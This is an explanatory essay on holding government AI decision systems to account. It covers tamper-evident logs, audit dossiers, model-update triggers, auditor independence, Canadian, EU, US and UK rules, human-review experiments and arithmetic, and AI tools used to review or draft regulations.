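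### A record that nobody can quietly rewrite

A log is an ordinary computer file, so someone with the right password can change it. A caseworker who ignored a letter or a manager who moved a threshold without permission would have a motive to do so.

Agencies can detect later changes to their records with a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. Changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to construct another file that matches. Each evening, the agency could fingerprint the day's records together with the previous day's fingerprint and send the result to the national auditor. If someone later rewrites a record from May, the recomputed fingerprints for that day and every day after it will not match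 the auditor's copies. This method does not detect false entries made before the day's fingerprint is taken.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors apply the same idea to the decision rule, in work that appeared under the title *Accountable Algorithms*. In simplified form, their method works as follows:

1. The agency writes down its rule, adds a long random number, and publishes the fingerprint of the two together before it decides any claims. Without the random number, outsiders could guess a simple rule. If they knew that the limit was somewhere between 1 and 24 months, they could fingerprint all 24 possibilities and see which one matched.
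2. The agency decides each claim and issues a zero-knowledge proof with it. This is a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that the rule behind the published fingerprint, applied to this claimant's data, gives this result.
3. If there is a dispute, a judge can order the agency to hand over the rule and the random number, fingerprint them, and compare the result with what the agency published.

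According to *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, anyone can check the integrity of the resulting logs, and the public gets an immediate guarantee that the agency made all its decisions under the same policy. The agency can't swap that policy for another, much as the *Chenery* rule stops an agency from swapping its reasons after someone sues.

The method can prove that an agency applied its rule consistently, but not that the rule is fair or that the data about the claimant was true. An agency that commits to a rule counting maternity leave as unemployment can prove that it applied the rule correctly to every mother it refuses. Australia could have proved that it applied its rule correctly to each Robodebt demand.

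Suppliers might like the method because it protects trade secrets. SAS could have kept its formula hidden while proving that it had scored every teacher in Houston with the same one. A teacher would then have known that nobody had singled her out, but not whether her score used the right pupils' results or measured good teaching. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) consider cases in which the designer never fully reveals the rules, and *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes government records that the public can audit even when both the data and the rules are secret. Secrecy is easy to defend for a claimant's data but much harder for the rule, because people can't plan their lives around a benefit rule they aren't allowed to read.

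Zero-knowledge proofs also take a lot of computation to produce for trained models. A summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site describes one project as a first step that still has to scale beyond logistic regression. The Allegheny risk score uses logistic regression, but a language model is far larger. Plain fingerprints take almost no computation, and an agency could start using them immediately.

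### Making the record part of the law

All this depends on the agency wanting to keep good records. Caputo proposes three changes to American law that would give it a legal reason to do so, building on the long-standing requirement of an administrative record.

An agency would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier" whenever it adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The Dossier would identify the system and its role, including whether officials who are free to overrule it ever do. It would describe the training data, the system's accuracy for different groups of people, and attempts to make it fail. It would also cover the monitoring plan, how much of a single decision can be reconstructed, every change since launch, the official responsible, and what the supplier's contract lets outsiders see. If the supplier claims a trade secret, the agency would have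 to say what is missing and why, and a court could examine the material in confidence. Caputo thinks that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights.

Much of this overlaps with the framework of Cobbe and colleagues, but the Dossier would have legal force. It would be part of the administrative record, so a claimant could challenge a decision by showing that the agency never tested the system on people like her. Caputo would ask for much less documentation for a system that only sorts mail.

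His second change concerns model updates. Agencies can't consult the public about every software patch, but a big enough update changes the rule that people live under. Caputo would treat an update as material if it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or particular groups of people. A different approval rate would count. Switching to a model that relies on medical evidence instead of work history might count, as might replacing the model's basic design. For a material update, the agency would have to revise the Dossier, announce the update and explain its likely effects.

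He is less clear about how much procedure this requires. He describes the duty as lighter than full notice and comment, but also says that a material change amends the rule in fact, so the existing amendment process should apply. For many rules, that process is notice and comment. An agency that updates its model four times a year would want to know whether material changes require it.

Under the third change, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had compiled the Dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent confirmation that the system met the standards. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by arguing that AI in general is untrustworthy. Agencies without audits would face more sceptical judges. Caputo prefers this to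 asking agencies to explain the model's output, because their explanations might sound plausible but have little to do with what the model did.

### A supplier updates the model overnight

Suppose the benefits agency rents its model over the internet, and the supplier replaces it with a new one. The agency tests models on a set of 1,000 old claims. The old model refused 300 of them and the new one refuses 310, a rise of one percentage point. If the agency's threshold for a material change were two points, it would conclude that nothing important had happened.

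But 200 of the test claims come from people with a gap in employment because of maternity leave or caring for a relative. The old model refused 50 of these (25%) and the new one refuses 85 (42.5%). Among the other 800 claims, refusals fell from 250 to 225, so the two changes almost cancel out in the total. Caputo's trigger would catch this because it covers particular groups as well as the overall rate, provided the agency had run enough repeats to rule out chance.

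An agency can find the problem only if it can tell which claimants belong to the group. The agency that refused our claimant had coded maternity leave as unemployment, so it couldn't have identified these 200 people. Comparing men with women might have helped it notice the problem. To test for other kinds of bias, it would need to hold data on religion or ethnic origin, which many claimants would rather it didn't have.

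The trigger also works only if someone tells the agency about the update. The contract must therefore fix the version, require notice of any replacement, and give the agency time to test the new model before that model decides real claims. Caputo wants audit rights in contracts and the ability to change suppliers, but his trigger depends even more on control over when a new model replaces the old one.

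If the agency finds out on Friday night and handles 400 claims a day, the new model will have decided 1,200 claims and probably refused about 370. A record of the model version lets the agency find and reopen those refusals. Without it, the agency would have to guess where to start, and a court might have to choose between cancelling thousands of sound decisions and leaving the bad ones in place. Caputo worries about the same choice and often favours sending the matter back to the agency without cancelling everything.

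Canada already has a version of both safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary software they use. The government must also keep the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it. These terms would have helped in Houston. A company that rents out a large language model may refuse to hand over a copy. A department that follows the Directive would then have to find another supplier or seek an exception.

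The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a new impact assessment when a department upgrades what a system can do or uses it on a different group of clients, but not when retraining has no significant effect on the system's analytical capabilities or functioning. A department could in good faith treat our Tuesday update as exempt, since the model does the same job and refuses almost the same number of people. Caputo's test is better here because it involves identifying who lost out from the change.

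### An agency picks its own auditor

Deferring to an audit is much riskier if the agency can choose the auditor. Suppose it hires a firm that hopes for more government work and gives the firm 1,000 past decisions to treat as correct. The model agrees with 970 of them, so the firm reports 97% accuracy. But the past decisions came from the database that coded maternity leave as unemployment, so the audit counts the model as correct when it repeats that mistake. Even though nobody lied, a court that deferred to this audit would presume that the system was reasonable.

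A mother who lost her benefit could rebut the presumption, but she would need to know where the test cases came from, and she would probably need an expert to explain why that matters. The published audit would help her only if it included the test data or a good description of the data.

Caputo recognises that an agency's internal auditors may lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots. He suggests also involving inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal centre that develops AI standards, and perhaps a central review office for the most consequential systems. That office might sit in the White House budget office, where after *Slaughter* it would answer to the same president as most of the agencies it reviewed. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it is a better choice for testing a programme the president favours, though Caputo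 says it would need more technical staff.

The Canadian Directive shows how easily the weaker arrangement, in which a department chooses its own reviewers, becomes normal. Departments must have outside experts review every system except those with the lowest impact, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells departments to select the reviewers themselves, and they can choose contractors. The department must publish the review or a plain summary of it before the system goes live. This is a real safeguard because outsiders can then criticise a weak review. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting American AI guidance to Canada, describes an independent audit as mandatory at the highest impact level, but the Directive's April 2023 text required only peer review by at least two experts at that level.

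An audit also goes out of date. If the firm tested version 4.1 in January and the supplier installed 4.2 in March, a court in May has no reason to defer to the January report unless someone has shown that the change was immaterial. Before it presumes anything, the court should ask who chose the auditor, who chose the test cases, and whether the version tested was the one that decided the claim.

### What four systems of rules require

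Canada's Directive has applied to new systems since April 2020. Before launching one, a department answers a questionnaire about the system and its likely effects. The score places the system at one of four levels, from level I, where the effects are small, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and often permanent. A system at level I or II can decide by itself, but at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior official has to approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, has to approve a level IV one.

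The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* states that safeguards don't lower a system's impact level, so a department can't reduce its duties by promising them. However, the department itself fills in the questionnaire that determines the level.

The Directive covers even systems that only assist an official, and it requires departments to document the system's decisions. It doesn't cover software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, so a program that counted six months of unemployment might be exempt. Robodebt's software divided annual income by 26, which also looks like a calculation, but this averaging replaced enquiries by compliance officers and so arguably replaced judgment. The exclusion is reasonable when the arithmetic is correct, but an agency that has made Robodebt's mistake will think its arithmetic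 is correct.

The American memorandum M-25-21 requires an agency to test "high-impact" AI, assess its impact and monitor it. If the agency decides that the AI isn't the principal basis for a decision, these duties don't apply. Canada's Directive is stronger on this point because it covers a system even if an official only sees the score it produces. Britain's transparency records describe a tool's purpose, its data and its part in a decision process. A journalist can learn from them that a department uses a risk score, but not what score a particular person received.

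The EU's AI Act is the law that comes closest to requiring the table for our claimant. Providers of high-risk systems must build them to log events automatically, and organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That is short, since an appeal can easily last longer. Public bodies must also assess how most of these systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. These duties don't yet bind a benefits agency, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027.

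Canada probably won't put its rules into a similar statute soon. *SCITUS* reports that Canada chose narrower measures over a general AI law in its national strategy of June 2026. The Directive therefore remains an internal government policy. Under its terms, the Treasury Board, which wrote it, also decides on sanctions.

### What governments actually publish

The best evidence on how registers work in practice comes from Canada, where *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in the federal register. It found that 86% were for internal use, mainly to make government more efficient. Entries give details such as a system's purpose, developer, data sources and status, but contain much less information about how officials use their discretion, what training they receive, or how uncertain the system's output is. The paper concludes that the register offers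 "visibility without contestability".

A system used only inside government can still harm the public. If a program that summarises files for caseworkers leaves out an employer's letter, a claimant could lose her benefit.

Das and colleagues read the entries without examining the systems or watching anyone use them, so a department may keep excellent records that it doesn't publish. One of them coded the entries and the others then discussed the coding, but they didn't measure how far independent readers would agree. Their judgment about what the register emphasises is open to argument, but readers can more easily verify that a register without version numbers or thresholds won't help anyone reconstruct a decision.

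The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promised that the register would explain how the government had trained each model and what it did about quality, bias, privacy and accountability. But the test of success required only a first version built from existing information, which the government marked as complete in December 2025. The government consulted the public on improvements early in 2026 and has said in its updates that it will report on the responses this autumn.

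Even this register came late. Global News reports that Joanna Redden, an academic at Western University in Ontario, had already compiled a database showing hundreds of federal uses of AI. Compliance with the older duty to publish impact assessments also looks patchy. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that these assessments are meant to be on the government's open data site "(and some are)".

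The American inventory and the Dutch register also have large gaps. Blank fields in a public register are the easiest kind of non-compliance to find, so if agencies leave them blank, there is little reason to assume that their unpublished logs are complete.

Caputo accepts that his proposal could end up as just more paperwork. It depends on agencies being able to reuse one good audit across thousands of decisions, so that the cost of checking grows more slowly than the government's use of AI. If the cost grows just as fast, he says, the proposal fails. Nobody has tried it yet, so there are no figures to show whether the cost would grow more slowly.

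### A program that reads the letters

Records may also go unread because there are too many of them. Caputo hopes that AI systems will eventually check every decision another AI system makes and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's program for checking California's food-assistance letters is an early example of software that reads official explanations.

In one of their cases, San Diego County ended a person's benefit because gross income was over the limit for a household of one. Under the program's rulebook, anyone above the limit was ineligible. The file listed $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The rule, the facts and the stated reason were consistent, so the letter passed. The researchers then changed only the outcome, to "eligible". The program reported a contradiction and named the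 income rule as its source.

They tested all 50 cases this way, once with the real outcome and once with the opposite one. The program separated consistent letters from inconsistent ones with nearly 98% accuracy. It was worse at identifying the rule that caused the conflict. It scored 0.83 for citizenship cases but only 0.51 for income cases, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and irrelevant rules.

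The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because the contradictions were artificial and crude. Most caseworkers would notice a letter that approves a benefit because the applicant earns too much. The test doesn't show how often the program would catch a county that used last year's limit or overlooked an exemption. A language model also translated both the regulations and the letters into logic, so if it misread a regulation, the program would apply the same wrong rule to every letter.

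Still, checking letters before they go out would cost little and would catch some errors that a tired official might miss. The loss of privacy is small if the agency runs the program itself, because it already holds the files. Which errors the program can catch depends on what is in the file. If its rulebook included the exemption for maternity leave and someone had entered the employer's letter, it would reject the letter refusing our claimant and point to the exemption. If the file held only the database entry, the program would find eight months of unemployment and a limit of six, and approve the letter.

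## What human reviewers catch and miss

The checking program approved the refusal because nobody had entered the employer's letter. A caseworker who opened the attachment would have spotted the mistake within a minute, and governments rely on human reviewers to catch such mistakes. Keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

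Legislators hope human overseers will make AI systems safer and more accurate, uphold human values and build public trust, according to *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision, one "on the loop" watches the system and can stop it, and one "out of the loop" does little more than choose to use it.

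### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum number of mistakes that an overseer must catch. The Digital Omnibus has postponed both articles for systems such as those that decide benefits.

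Article 22 of the GDPR already governs decisions that software makes alone. If a person agreed to such a decision, or a contract required it, she can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. If a national law authorised the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. How many decisions these protections cover depends on how much an official has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

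Britain kept this rule when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention when they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The new law treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and a caseworker signing refusals without reading them probably doesn't qualify as such involvement. But for many decisions, the law now requires a human to look at the case only after the person has complained.

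In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight of high-impact AI, train the people who operate it and, where feasible, build in a fail-safe. An agency can meet its duty to offer human review through its existing appeals process. The memorandum lets each agency decide what oversight is suitable.

The best-known criticism of such rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials remain free to overrule it, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He argued that all of them depended on people being able to oversee the software, although the evidence suggested that people mostly couldn't. He also thought the policies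 did harm, because an agency could defend a bad system by pointing to the official who supervised it.

### What happens when people see a machine's advice

The usual worry is that officials will accept whatever the computer recommends. Experiments give a more complicated picture.

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work Gaudeul and colleagues cite, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the human-expert group.

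The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from a machine or a person again made no difference.

They then tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither extra trust in the algorithm nor selective adherence. The test took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist a biased recommendation, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in a human expert, and people may trust both too much, so the results don't show that participants checked the predictions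 carefully enough.

Dutch police officers behaved much like the participants in the second experiment. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the advice when it agreed with their professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not change their trust. Officers who judge advice this way may well reject foolish recommendations, but they may also reject sound ones that conflict with their prejudices.

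### Fourteen hundred recruiters and bankers

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a larger test of both possibilities. The researchers first recruited 528 Italians and Germans as "applicants". Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

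The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict who would do well. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

Finally, 1,411 professionals in recruitment and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned more if the applicants they chose had solved more addition problems, and bankers earned more if theirs had repaid more. One group chose without AI grades, one saw the fair AI's grades, and one saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

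Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. However, the researchers may have overstated how good the advice was, because they had no separate group of applicants to test the models on.

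Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the advice changed who they chose. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared in the group with the fair AI, and the group with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI reduced bias about gender but not about nationality, and each professional's own preferences mattered as much with AI as without it.

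Advice that people mostly ignored could still reverse a bias, probably because the professionals' own preferences differed and partly cancelled out, while the AI pushed everyone in the same direction. An agency could therefore see its caseworkers disagree with the AI every day and wrongly conclude that the AI's bias wasn't affecting decisions.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. Officials often have the same problem. For example, a caseworker may never learn what happened to a family she refused.

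People can follow an AI's advice much more closely than this. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a study in which Aylin Caliskan and her colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates had equal credentials, and their race was signalled by names and affiliations such as "Asian Student Union Treasurer". Participants showed no racial preference when they chose alone or saw neutral advice from a simulated AI. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they favoured it too in up to 90% of cases.

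The difference between 55% and 90% is probably due largely to the tasks. The Washington participants had no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so the recommendation could decide their choice. The European professionals saw differences in education, income and interview scores, and had money at stake. A caseworker is probably most vulnerable to bad advice on borderline claims, where the file gives her no strong reason to disagree. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by a useful but small 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

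Neither experiment involved real public decisions, and good comparisons of people, machines and the two together are still rare. Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers criticize recruitment research for lacking such comparisons in a 2026 paper announced on NERDS, their research group's site.

### When staff caught the mistake

The best evidence that human review can help comes from child protection staff who use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show them wrong risk scores. Staff overruled the tool more often when its score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. Green acknowledges that people corrected many of the algorithm's errors in this case, but he also describes research in which people made things worse by overruling an algorithm.

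The Allegheny staff had heard the caller's account, which the tool had not used, and could look at the family's records themselves. They also made such decisions for a living. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it is much less likely to notice that something is wrong.

The time reviewers have also affects what they catch. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (reported by Ford School, 2025). The caseworker in our example spent 1 minute 50 seconds on the refusal and never opened the attachment.

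### Review that adds more mistakes than it removes

Suppose an agency's AI system makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions a year, and 5% are wrong. Caseworkers review every decision and overturn 30% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. In this invented example, the reviewers are 15 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

The caseworkers correct 1,500 of the 5,000 wrong decisions, but they also change 1,900 of the 95,000 right decisions to wrong ones. Their review therefore raises the number of errors from 5,000 to 5,400. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 100,000 decisions takes about 16,700 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people.

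To find out when review starts to help, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of right decisions that they overturn. Review removes *e* × *c* errors per decision and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. It therefore reduces errors only if

**c > f × (1 − e) ÷ e**

Here, that is 0.02 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 0.38. The caseworkers would have to overturn more than 38% of the wrong decisions, rather than 30%. Or they could keep catching 30% but wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.6% of the right ones.

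The threshold rises quickly as the system improves, so reviewers who reduce errors in an inaccurate system can increase them in an accurate one. If only 1% of the system's decisions were wrong, the same formula would give a threshold of 198%, which is impossible to meet. Even reviewers who caught all 1,000 errors would add 1,980 by overturning 2% of the right decisions. If the system were wrong 20% of the time, these caseworkers would remove 6,000 errors and add 1,600.

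An agency can find out whether its reviewers reduce errors without knowing *c* or *f*. They do if more than half of the decisions they overturn were wrong. In the example, they overturn 3,400 decisions, of which 1,500, or 44%, were wrong, so they add errors. To check this in practice, the agency could give a random sample of 200 overturned decisions to its best staff, with plenty of time, and count how many were wrong. This would take a few hundred hours, compared with the 16,700 hours spent on review.

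The result changes if, as in the earlier comparison of an official with an expert, wrongly refusing someone is ten times as bad as wrongly paying someone. Suppose all 100,000 decisions are refusals. The harm before review is 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 units. After review, it is 3,500 × 10 = 35,000 units for the people still wrongly refused, plus 1,900 for the new wrong payments, or 36,900 in total. Review is worthwhile in this case, even though it increases the number of errors.

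This arithmetic supports Green's proposal to shift from relying on individual overseers to "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed human review works, and the public would then have a say before the system went live. The arithmetic also suggests that Green's criticism is too broad if read as a reason to give up on human reviewers. Whether they help depends on what mistakes the system makes, what information the reviewers have and which cases they see, and an agency can change all three.

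### Which cases reviewers should see

Reviewing every case leaves reviewers very little time for each one. The agency could instead spend 2,000 hours reviewing 2,000 randomly chosen decisions for an hour each. If an hour is enough to judge a decision correctly, reviewers would find about 100 errors and could estimate that 4% to 6% of all decisions were wrong.

This does not directly help the other 4,900 people. But if 40 of the 100 errors came from recording maternity leave as unemployment, that fault probably accounts for around 2,000 errors in the whole caseload. The agency could fix the database and reopen those claims, which would correct more errors than the hurried review of every case. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare mistakes. A fault that affected only 20 people in 100,000 would have about a one in three chance of appearing in the sample.

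Review on appeal works differently because claimants choose the cases. Suppose 20% of people with wrong decisions appeal, but only 1% of those with right ones. That gives 1,000 appeals against wrong decisions and 950 against right ones, so about half of the 1,950 appeals concern real mistakes. Even the hurried caseworkers would correct more errors than they introduced, removing 300 and adding 19. If spending an hour on each case and talking to the claimant let them catch 80% of the errors while wrongly changing 5% of the right decisions, they would remove 800 errors and add about 48.

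Appeals are therefore an efficient use of a reviewer's time, but in this example 4,000 people with wrong decisions never appeal. They may be ill, may not understand the letter, or may assume the computer is right. Nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. A government that relies on appeals alone, as British law now allows for many automated decisions, will also be misled about which mistakes its system makes.

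Another option is to have a caseworker decide the claim without seeing the machine's answer. Participants in the Washington experiment chose fairly until they saw a biased recommendation, which is a good reason to do this. If caseworkers were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the machine, they would disagree with it on 14,000 of the 100,000 claims. The machine would be right on 9,500 of these and the caseworker on 4,500, so a third person would have to review them all. Nobody would notice the 500 claims on which both made the same mistake.

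At half an hour per decision, this would take 50,000 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. It makes more sense for decisions that could ruin someone's life, or for checking the random sample. On 2,000 claims, it would take 1,000 hours, plus an hour for each of about 280 disagreements, and would reveal about 90 of the 100 errors. It would also keep caseworkers in practice at deciding claims unaided.

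The caseworker has to work from the original documents. If she sees only the database entry "unemployed", she will repeat the machine's mistake, however independent she feels. The AI Act has a related rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But both know that the machine has found a match, so their judgments are not independent of its result.

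### Freedom to disagree

None of these arrangements will work if disagreeing with the machine gets a caseworker into trouble. If she must write a page to overrule it but can agree with one click, she will probably agree when she is busy. She will probably also agree if her manager asks about every claim she approved against the machine's advice but never about a refusal.

Caputo suggests that agencies randomly check whether officials approve recommendations faster than anyone could read the files. He also suggests tracking how often each official overrules the system. If an official never does so, or seems to do so at random, the agency could treat that as evidence that there is no real oversight. For the most serious decisions, officials would have to give their own reasons rather than just accept or reject the output.

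Requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement is a good idea because it removes the penalty for disagreeing. The rate of disagreement alone is a poor measure of how carefully officials review decisions. An official who checks every file of a very accurate system will rarely overrule it, and one who knows managers are watching her rate can overrule a few harmless decisions each week to raise it. The European experiment also points to a risk that people may use their freedom to favour applicants like themselves, so Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to review overrides and monitor final outcomes for bias.

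A better test is to put some files with known answers into the caseworkers' normal queue, without issuing decisions on them. If 100 of these files have a wrong recommendation and 100 have a right one, the agency can count how many of each a caseworker overturns. It can then tell her the results, giving her the feedback that the recruiters and bankers lacked. Staff should know that such files exist, and managers should use the results to give people more time or better information before using them to punish anyone.

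### AI tools for judges and legislators

Courts and parliaments may have plenty of authority to disagree with an agency, but their staff have little time to review a record that can run to thousands of pages. Caputo thinks AI can help by making the record easier to question.

He imagines a database of major rules and their records, which congressional staff could search in ordinary language. They might ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, what alternatives the agency considered, or which words in the statute it relied on. The system could alert a legislator when a new rule stretched the meaning of a term she cared about, so that Congress could respond before the dispute reached a court. Judges could query the same record, and similar tools could help claimants without lawyers understand what evidence an appeal needs.

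The tools might be especially useful for finding value judgments inside calculations. Suppose a hypothetical rule costs $5 billion now and prevents 1,000 deaths in 20 years. If the agency values each life saved at $12 million, the benefit is $12 billion. Economists usually value future benefits less than present ones. Discounted by 3% a year, the benefit is worth about $6.6 billion today and the rule passes, but at 7% it is worth about $3.1 billion and the rule fails. The record might mention the rate only once in hundreds of pages. A tool that recalculated the result at several rates would let a legislator see that the decision depends on how much people living 20 years from now should count.

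Caputo's case is strong here because the alternative is often no review. A member of Congress with a small staff won't read page 640 unless somebody points to it. He also argues that checking an answer generally takes less work than producing one.

But a judge who can't assess an agency's scientific model may be equally unable to assess an AI tool's explanation of it. She would then depend on the tool instead of the agency. Caputo wants such tools to cite the documents behind their explanations, which partly solves this problem. If the tool reports that the agency ignored a study, the judge's clerk can check the record, so the judge can weigh the tool's advice instead of merely following it.

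Citations don't help a reviewer notice what the tool leaves out. Suppose the record contains ten serious objections to a rule and the tool reports eight, each with a correct page number. The clerk can check all eight without learning that two are missing. To find them, she would have to read the whole record, which the tool was meant to spare her. Caputo's claim that checking takes little effort is therefore much more convincing for what a tool reports than for what it omits.

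Omissions may also be deliberate. Caputo worries that an agency could design its own explanatory chatbot to emphasise a rule's benefits and play down its costs. He suggests legally requiring agencies to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, having an independent body check samples of the chatbot's output, and letting people sue over biased explanations. He also worries that companies could gain power over government by supplying the tools it depends on.

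### How independent the second system has to be

A second system is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Buying it from a different company helps but isn't enough, because two models may have learned from much of the same text and so make the same mistakes. High general accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose a checking program catches 90% of errors that testers plant at random, but only 40% of the errors the agency's own system makes, because both programs misread the same kind of document. It would miss 3,000 of the 5,000 errors in our example, rather than the 500 we would expect from its advertised accuracy.

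The relevant test therefore uses the first system's real mistakes. An agency's auditor could collect these from successful appeals and from the random sample of cases that people decided without seeing the machine's answer. The sample is essential because appeals leave out everyone who gave up. For a tool that reads rulemaking records, specialists could first list the serious weaknesses in a few old records, then run the tool on those records and count how many of the weaknesses it finds.

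The second system also needs its own access to the evidence, such as the employer's letter rather than the agency's database entry. Like a human reviewer, it should reach an answer before it sees the first system's answer or explanation.

Who controls a review tool matters as much as the technology behind it. A court or legislature should be able to choose the tool, set its instructions and replace it without the agency's permission. Caputo suggests that bodies working for Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office or the Congressional Research Service, could develop and maintain the tools its members use. That would be better than borrowing the agency's chatbot, but Congress would still need to avoid depending on a supplier that also sells the agency its decision system.

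In a lawsuit, the two sides can provide some of this independence. An environmental group and a trade association have opposite reasons to search a record, and each can point out what the other's tool left out. Caputo concedes that wealthy parties will have better tools, so a claimant facing an agency alone will need public help. The judge should still base her ruling on documents that both sides could read and dispute, rather than on a summary that only she has seen.

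## Letting AI systems draft or set policy

An AI tool that can find weak points in an agency's long rule can also help write the next one. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, agencies could use AI to choose subjects for new rules, find patterns in data when deciding what a rule should require, draft the official explanation and reply to public comments. Another post on the blog describes a "maximalist vision" in which a language model does all of this and officials barely look at the result.

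### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write safety regulations with Google's Gemini. One employee recalled that at a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He gave it a topic and it produced something that looked like a proposed rule, although another employee remembered that the text for the federal code was missing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete drafts within 30 days and thought Gemini should need only 20 minutes of that time. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of a meeting. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not yet been published.

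The formal procedure stays the same when an agency uses AI to draft a rule. An official signs the rule, the public can comment on the proposal, and people whom the final rule harms can usually sue. But they probably won't know whether a language model wrote it. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law scholar at Ohio State University, argues that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rules and that readers can fail to detect it (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Someone who wants to challenge improper use of AI therefore can't tell which rule to challenge.

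This hardly matters in many lawsuits, since the foundry owner can challenge a bad argument about fine dust without knowing who wrote it. But if he suspects that no official considered his comment, he needs to know whether software sorted it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

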